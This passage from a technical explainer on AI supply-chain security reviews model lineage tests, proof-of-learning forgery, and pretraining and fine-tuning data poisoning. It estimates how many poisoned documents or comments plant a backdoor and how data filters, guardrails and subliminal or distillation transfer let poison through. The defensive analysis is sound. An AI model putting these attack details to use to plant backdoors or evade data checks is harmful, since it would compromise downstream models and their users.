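Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test. They make, say, 99 copies of model A with the units shuffled at random, then measure how similar each copy is to model B. If A and B began from independent random weights, A's original order is just one more random order, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Ignoring ties,

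*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as the original) ÷ (1 + number of copies).

If the original beats all 99 copies, *p* is 0.01. An unrelated model would do that well only one time in a hundred, whatever data either model trained on.

Reaching a much smaller *p* in this way would take an enormous number of copies. A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and measures how well the pairing preserves the units' order. With five units, unrelated models would pair up in perfect order once in 120 tries, and with ten units, once in 3.6 million. The test then combines the results from all layers. If each of 32 layers gave a *p* of 0.01, the combined *p* would be about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

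Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the faster version, the reported *p*-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, even for a model trained on another 750 billion tokens starting from its parent's weights. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights, and the tests correctly classified them as unrelated. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. One descendant of Llama 2 produced outputs further from its parent's than some unrelated models did.

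Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes little effort and doesn't affect the output. A more robust version relies on each unit having two sets of incoming weights, whose results the layer multiplies together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way generally changes what the model does. Their test therefore pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and measures whether the pairings agree. It still worked when they replaced each of a model's 32 main processing blocks, one at a time, with a block trained from scratch. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved as a proper *p*-value should across 141 pairs of unrelated models.

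When a supplier offers a model only as an online service, the team can't see the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test such a model by sending random prompts to it and its possible parent and counting how often both give the same next token. They do the same with a set of control models that are not its parents. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect model agrees with the possible parent 600 times and with the closest control 500 times. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. If the possible parent's count were 520, *p* would be about 0.19, which is no evidence of descent. To pass the test, the possible parent must agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, and the threshold for significance gets stricter as the number of controls grows.

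On more than 600 models, this method had 90–95% precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) and 80–90% recall (the share of real descendants that it found). At the middle of those ranges, it would find 85 of every 100 real descendants and wrongly flag about 7 other models. Two medical models trained on similar data may agree for reasons unrelated to descent, and poorly chosen controls can cause both false matches and missed descendants. Nikolić and colleagues don't consider suppliers who alter their models' outputs to escape detection. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs the source model's full next-token scores but only text from the suspect model, doesn't consider them either.

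A positive result shows the coding team that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first or what anyone did to them afterwards. A negative result doesn't rule out influence, because Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it began from its own random weights, even if it then trained entirely on another model's answers. Lineage tests are most useful after someone discovers a backdoor in a popular model and other builders need to find its unlabelled descendants.

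### Did the declared data and code produce these weights?

A supplier could support its account of how it trained a model by letting an auditor repeat parts of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, originally so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. With later refinements, it goes like this:

1. Before training, the supplier publishes hashes of the code, the ordered data and the random seed that determines the starting weights.
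2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the training state, and publishes its hash.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints and reruns them on the declared data.
4. The auditor compares each result with the supplier's next checkpoint.

Sampling is much cheaper than repeating the whole run, but it is likely to miss a small alteration. Suppose the auditor reruns 10 of a run's 1,000 intervals, chosen at random. If the supplier slipped undeclared data into 100 intervals, the auditor has a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If the supplier altered only one interval, the chance is 1%, and the auditor would have to rerun 950 to raise it to 95%. At the cost of Olmo 3's final run, rerunning 10 intervals would cost about $27,500 and rerunning 950 about $2.6 million. Storing the checkpoints is expensive too, because each has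 to include the weights and, typically, two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, a 32-billion-weight model needs 384 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 384 terabytes for a thousand.

The comparison in the last step can't require an exact match, because computers round after each operation and parallel chips vary the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Even an honest rerun therefore produces weights that are only close to the next checkpoint, so the auditor has to accept any result within a certain distance.

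A forger can use that tolerance by starting from a finished model and inventing a history in which every step is small enough to pass. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that forging a proof could take less work than training the model. Several of the original designers co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* a year later.

Researchers have since made forgery harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model briefly memorizes its most recent training examples. A real checkpoint should predict the data it has just trained on a little better than similar data it hasn't reached yet, and a made-up training history is likely to lack this pattern. However, a few extra poisoned examples would barely change the pattern, so the check could miss them.

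Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed the rounding problem by calculating at higher precision, rounding the results, and recording the rounding direction in close cases so that the auditor could round them the same way. Reruns on three types of Nvidia chip matched exactly. Their largest model had 117 million weights, about 1/270 as many as the larger Olmo 3.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a supplier prove that it followed the declared training procedure without revealing its data, but they are far from practical use. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image network with 10 million weights, and training a large language model takes many thousands of steps.

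An auditor can't begin without the training data, which few makers publish. Olmo 3's training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are all public, so an outsider can search the training text for a suspicious phrase or try to repeat part of the run. For their false-alarm check, Zhu and colleagues used an earlier OLMo recipe to train two models with 7 billion weights on up to 18 billion tokens each. They deliberately chose new random starting weights and were not trying to reproduce the released model. Outside models, including QwQ and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of Olmo 3's training examples, and an auditor can't fully trace those examples because the full training data for QwQ and DeepSeek R1 are not public.

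Small ingredients are far easier to audit. The coding team could ask the adapter's author for the training data and script and repeat the entire run, which might take a few hours on one machine. It could then use its own adapter instead of the author's, so it wouldn't need to compare the two. It would still have to inspect the data for poisoning.

### What suppliers publish, and what the law requires

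Signing is still far from routine. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the OpenSSF standard, cites Nvidia's NGC catalogue as an adopter, but there is no reliable public figure for the share of popular models that are signed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) refers to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which could make Nvidia's role more important.

Written documentation is more common. Liang and colleagues analysed some 32,000 model cards, the description pages on Hugging Face. They found that fewer than half of the models had a card in 2022, but that those models received about nine-tenths of the downloads. The uploader writes the card, and an impostor can copy one in seconds.

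Official guidance goes further than the law, but it is not binding. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and several allied agencies advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from, check it with hashes and sign trusted versions. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the builders who use their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not require them to sign their weights. It also exempts makers of free and open-source models from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk, so a builder who downloads open weights may be entitled to less information than one who pays for a closed model.

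## Estimating the risk from poisoned pretraining data

The coding team can hash every file it downloads, but a hash of the base weights contains no information about the text they were trained on, most of which strangers wrote. The danger depends on how many of an attacker's documents reach the training set and how many it takes to plant a backdoor. Researchers have measured both quantities, but in separate experiments whose results are hard to combine.

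### How much poison gets in

For years, papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

One way to poison pretraining data is to buy expired domains. Many image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in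 a private copy of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but model makers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before the program copied it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts first.

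Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-link attack in two image datasets and found none. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

They also proposed defences, which have drawbacks. Six of the datasets now include a hash of every image for downloaders to check. But of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes, presumably because many sites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images. For Wikipedia, holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no editors.

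General crawls supply most pretraining text, while Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the comments with their own, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 tools, without posting anything on real sites. The table shows what happened to 186,000 randomly chosen pages at each step.

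| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,324 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 4,547 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 529 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 249 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, so the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

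0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would then take about 250 ÷ 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 attempts.

That figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 posts. But the figure also leaves out some obstacles. In a wider count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. An attacker who kept to those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find 6,300 places to post. Spam filters and moderators would add to the work. If they removed nine in ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would need 63,000 posts, which is still feasible for an automated program. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently from the makers of Dolma 3.

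Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that someone tries to poison every page in the archive, so it shows how much an attacker could poison rather than how much one probably would.

Careful wording doesn't seem to help the attacker much. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, and the comment is a small part of it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with the attacker's comments.

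Advertisements fail as a route into training data, although they also put strangers' text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which the crawler doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

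Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues put four kinds into pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%.

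Rewriting is therefore much better at breaking backdoors that depend on an odd fixed phrase than at removing propaganda. If the trigger survives rewriting 6.7% of the time, an attacker would need about 2.8 million attempts instead of 186,000. Rewriting protects only the text that the developer rewrites, and the rewriting model is another upstream ingredient that might be compromised.

### How much is enough

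Until recently, researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. They typically assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the attacker needs more poison as models and datasets grow.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. In each set-up they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

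The payload was gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. This measure averages over outputs, whereas an attack success rate would count how many show the payload.

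With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack.

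The results for the four model sizes match more closely with 500 documents than with 250. According to Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, the increases for the four sizes ended between about 355 and 460 with 500 documents. With 250, the smallest model's increase reached only about 240, while the others ended roughly between 400 and 520. In most runs, the gibberish appeared after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, which fits the failure at 100. No runs used an amount between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

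Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too. Ordinary documents don't contain it, so additional clean text does little to change what the model predicts after it.

Souly and colleagues checked the result on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose makers published checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the attack was meant to make the model switch from English to German. A model processes its data in batches and updates its weights after each one. Souly and colleagues resumed training halfway through and varied both how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned, from 10% to 50%. The number of poisoned documents the model had trained on predicted the attack's success, whatever share of the data they made up. Density had a smaller effect.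 The attack needed more poisoned documents when they were packed into fewer batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

To test whether the timing of the poison matters, the researchers gave Pythia several batches made entirely of poison about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, the attack success rate was high after four batches at all three points, so the amount of clean text already seen made little difference. However, four batches contain about 4,100 documents, many more than 250. The small, constant number therefore applies to poison spread thinly through the data, as it normally would be in text collected from the web.

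The experiments leave several gaps. Gibberish is an easy payload to learn, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faulty code or bypass safety training. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many. None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training, so the study doesn't establish that the backdoors would survive it and reach users. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) examines that question for agents.

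The number of comments needed to plant a backdoor depends on whether the total amount of poisoned text matters or the number of separate encounters with the trigger. The poisoned documents in the 72 models' training data averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the number of encounters matters, 250 surviving comments might be enough, which would take about 186,000 attempts on random pages. If the total amount of text matters, matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents would take 8,400 surviving comments, or about 6.2 million attempts on random pages or 212,000 posts on pages with comment sections. Nobody has published an experiment that tests which of the two matters.

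Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never the main limit on attackers, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. This seems right for someone who controls a website, but a person posting comments can't add as much text.

Graf and colleagues came closest to a combined test. They trained five models on web text mixed with short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The passages contained no trigger, so they produced a general bias rather than a backdoor. When they made up 0.001% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Most of that shift disappeared after fine-tuning. At the same percentage, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, shifted by only 3 percentage points, but it had seen about 26,000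 poisoned tokens, compared with about 520,000 for the larger model. This is consistent with the amount of poison mattering more than its share of the data, though the models also differed in size.

### A theory of general damage

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study this general damage and do not measure backdoors. They compare a poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way, using clean text:

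Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

In their own training runs with Olmo-style models, Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The exponent *a* was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

There is a simple argument that *a* should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model's weights close to a point where its error is lowest. If the error varies smoothly with the weights, then for small changes it increases with the square of the distance from that point. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, so halving the poison should quarter the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model gives whole-number exponents, so a fractional exponent must come from a less smooth model.

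They find a possible source in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The learner has to estimate *P* coefficients from *D* examples, each of which carries information about only one coefficient. The chance that a clean example's size exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a lower *q* means more extreme examples. A share ε of the examples have false labels. The learner caps the influence of any one example at τ. A low cap discards information from rare, large clean examples, while a high cap lets each false label do more harm. The best cap balances these two losses and depends on the amount of data.

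When each coefficient has only a few examples, most coefficients meet no poison at all. Any coefficient that does meet it ends up badly wrong, because there are too few clean examples to outweigh the false one. For constants *K* and *C*,

damage ≈ *K*τ^(−*q*) + *C*ετ².

As the cap τ rises, the first term falls and the second grows. They balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(*q*+2)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

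When data are plentiful, every coefficient meets some poison, but many clean examples dilute it. The two errors now add together before squaring:

damage ≈ (*A*τ^(−(*q*−1)) + *B*ετ)²,

up to a constant factor. The best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/*q*), and the damage to ε^(2−2/*q*).

For *q* = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Removing 99% of the poison would then cut the damage to a tenth with scarce data and to a hundredth with plentiful data. Simulations matched both formulas for *q* from 1.5 to 4. Scarce data make the learner more sensitive to small amounts of poison whenever *q* is above √5 − 1, or about 1.24.

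The connection to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues propose that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns some combinations of weights so slowly that training ends before it has finished learning them. This would require learning speeds to vary extremely widely, and they found such variation in a model with 168 million weights. They also poisoned larger shares of the data than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small ε.

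The theory gives a rough estimate of how little a backdoor's poison might affect overall quality. Suppose the law held, with a constant factor of 1, at 0.00016%, the share of poison that worked on the 13-billion-weight model. Perplexity on clean text would rise by 0.13% with an exponent of 1/2 and by 0.00016% with an exponent of 1. A builder without a matched clean model could not notice either increase.

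### What a filter would have to achieve

Suppose 2,500 planted documents reach a model maker's raw data, and the maker wants fewer than 100 to remain, since 100 were too few in the 72 models. If the filter's recall, the share of planted documents it catches, is *r*, then

2,500 × (1 − *r*) < 100, so *r* must exceed 96%.

If an attacker plants 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 90% of them would leave 250, the number that worked at every model size tested. A filter that catches 96% would leave 100, but even that does not guarantee safety, because an attack with another payload or on a larger model might need fewer than 100.

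The filter will also flag clean documents. If the raw data contain 6 billion documents, roughly the size of Olmo 3's training text at 1,000 tokens each, a filter with 96% recall gives these results:

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Clean documents discarded | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.001% | 60,000 | 1 in 26 |
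| 0.0001% | 6,000 | 2 in 7 |

A model maker loses almost nothing by discarding 6 million documents out of 6 billion, but investigating them at one minute each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. The maker can therefore use a filter to reduce the risk, but probably not to find out whether anyone attacked. A filter that flags unusual text is also likely to remove rare languages, source code and logs, and code and logs are necessary for training a coding model.

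The calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each planted document independently. But one attacker's documents may resemble one another, so a filter with 96% average recall might catch nearly all of one campaign and nearly none of the next. The attacker can also test documents against publicly released filters before posting them.

Recall alone is a misleading measure of a filter. The Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the pages carrying planted comments, which would leave about 138 of 2,500. But they also removed 92.8% of the pages with genuine comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. An attacker can make up for these losses by posting more, and the figure of 186,000 attempts already accounts for them.

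Another approach is to search the data for suspicious phrases followed by suspicious text, but this can miss some poisoning. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither appears in its training data. Their aim was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset plant a secret in it and later test whether someone else's model had trained on it.

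The method works because every training example pushes the weights in some direction. Bouaziz and colleagues worked out the direction the secret pair would push them, then used an optimisation program to find other text that pushed in nearly the same direction. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights learned the secrets. A model not trained on the data would have had about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing as well as the largest of these. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

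That number is strong evidence that the model learned something, but it overstates how useful the method would be for an attack. An attempt counted as a success whenever a secret token was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, even if the model would normally have written something else. The responses were at most ten tokens long. The attacker also has to train a similar model first and know the target model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The planted text was an obvious jumble of words, and an ordinary quality classifier flagged every piece of it. Filtering for bad writing therefore works here, but searching for the trigger would find nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the text less conspicuous.

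Choosing sources avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing crawls from different dates to find newly added text. Removing comments seems worthwhile, since only 3.4% of pages have them and the main text can stay, but it doesn't stop an attacker who owns a website. For that case, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many independent sites, which would also remove much rare and useful information. Smaller languages need extra care, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large part of their text. Wikipedia was also easier to poison in 22 of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues checked than in English.

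The coding team can't apply any of these measures to a model that has already been trained, but it can prefer a maker that pins its data with hashes, strips comments and explains its filters. Graf and colleagues warn that publishing such details also helps attackers, who can rehearse against the same tools. Publishing them still seems better for the team, because Graf and colleagues saw little improvement when they rehearsed this way themselves, and because outsiders can search the data, as they can for Olmo 3.

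## Accepting fine-tuning data, other models' outputs and adapters

The coding team can't change its base model's pretraining text, but it chooses everything it adds afterwards: the public question set, any answers that other models wrote, and the stranger's adapter. These ingredients are small enough to read in part, and the team can sometimes replace them.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets

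Souly and colleagues repeated their pretraining experiment with fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary requests with helpful replies, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests that contained a trigger and received harmful answers. They wanted a model that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each configuration five times. The number of poisoned examples determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

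The order of the examples also mattered, and the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread at random through the data. When they all came at the end, the attack succeeded with 100 of them but not with 20. Souly and colleagues suspect that the harmless training beforehand made the behaviour harder to learn. The attacker also needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower.

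Two other studies found similarly small numbers. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces (records of what an agent saw and did) so that an agent trained on them would leak user data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned the training data of an adapter that detects attempts to hijack a model through its input.

| Trained system | Clean examples | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
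|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 4,000 | 40 (0% attack success) | 100 (97%) |
| Web-browsing agent | 45,000 | Below 225 (0%) | 454 (99%) |
| Adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights | 546 | 10 (2%) | 25 (100%) |
| Adapter for a model with 7 billion weights | 546 | 5 (26%) | 15 (96%) |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show how the threshold depends on the amount of clean data, so the evidence that adding clean data doesn't help comes from Souly and colleagues. If 100 bad examples are enough for the coding team's set of 50,000, the attacker needs to write only 0.2% of it.

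Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, on the poisoned traces. The highest detection rate was only 7.8%, and the model that achieved it also flagged 51.8% of the clean traces in the same set, apparently because ordinary customer-service records contain addresses and card numbers.

In preference data, an attacker can leave both replies unchanged and swap the label marking which is better. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained adapters on 200 comparisons about harmlessness with the labels reversed. Models with these adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for models with ordinary adapters. Part of that gap may come from the training method, because the ordinary adapters learned from single replies rather than comparisons.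 Models with adapters trained on reversed comparisons about helpfulness complied with 15.3%, which is probably the fairer baseline.

Preference data can also carry a trigger, although Paul's adapters had none. Souly and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons used to train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues built a benchmark that covers many attacks on preference training. Neither study tested whether the number of bad comparisons matters more than their share of the data.

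### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Other models wrote many of the answers in public fine-tuning sets. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

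1. A system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the conversation, tells the teacher to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter deletes any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student with the same base weights trains on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names the cat more often than before.

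Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the replies, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. In their own version with Qwen2.5-7B, the base model mentioned owls in none of 300 replies to questions about choosing an animal. Teachers trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time, and students trained only on the teachers' numbers did so 55.6% of the time. They then had each student write numbers to train a fresh copy of the base model, and after ten generations the rate was still 21.1%. They chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of the output passed the filter, so a typical teacher might have less influence.

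Better filtering wouldn't help here, because no single reply contains anything about owls. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, and the student learns this from thousands of replies together.

A short calculation shows why this can change the student's taste in animals. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the preference. For any set of prompts, let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

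δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind.

The calculation depends on a shared starting point. If the two models began from different random weights, δ does not predict how the student will change. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models.

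A student can move towards its teacher without showing the teacher's preference. It learns from sampled numbers rather than the teacher's exact probabilities, which adds noise. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning as an attempt to recover the teacher's change from these noisy samples, which works better with more data. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the adapter's rank, a setting that controls how many weights it has. Qwen2.5-7B originally named wolves in 8.9% of replies. Students of a wolf-loving teacher did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, so they call it a fragile artefact. But a team that uses LoRA to save money may be working in the range where the effect is strongest.

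The preference can also depend on the system prompt. The rank-32 student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 12.9% with an empty one. Another student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of replies with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default. The system prompt worked like a trigger even though nobody had planted one. The team should therefore test its model with the system prompt it will use in deployment.

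Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that subliminal learning can work between models with different base weights when the training data consists of answers to ordinary questions instead of numbers. Harmful uses had looked unlikely while teacher and student had to share base weights. They told a Gemma model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly, then deleted every reply that mentioned the target or that a judging model thought favourable to it. The remaining data seemed to teach only brevity, but models from other families still picked up the preference. After training, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of replies to questions about favourites, Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, and the newer Gemma-4-12B in 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

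Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that work on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. One used a model to rewrite every reply, and another used a judging model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples to sort replies into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, but it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A version of the attack in which a password switches on the preference also got past the defences.

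Dilution seems to work against this attack. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for triggers. The likely reason is that clean answers counteract a general preference but not a response to a rare trigger. Draganov and colleagues mostly used sets in which every example was poisoned, so the danger is greatest when a single teacher writes the whole set.

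*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method that can identify a subliminally transferred trait without advance knowledge of what the trait is. The method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, which a backdoor doesn't, and the experiments used a single Qwen model.

### Backdoored teachers and deceived teachers

A teacher model may have a backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares students of backdoored teachers with students that trained on the same data without a teacher. For Llama and Gemma students, 150 poisoned pairs planted a backdoor about as well as a backdoored teacher did, so checking the teacher does not replace checking the data. Removing prompts that contained the trigger stopped a simple backdoor in every model family, but not backdoors whose triggers have several parts. A student can also look safer than its teacher just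 because the tester put the trigger in the wrong place in the prompt.

Filtering the replies gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies only the teacher, while a few prompts in the student's data happen to contain the trigger. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) examines models that read images, with a backdoor that makes them refuse. The backdoor still spread when every training reply containing a refusal was removed, because the teacher's probabilities favoured refusing even where the text contained no refusal. These probabilities were not enough to start the spread when there was very little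 data containing the trigger.

An attacker may not need to plant a trigger in the student's data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers in which the trigger is a visual pattern that occurs naturally in clean pictures.

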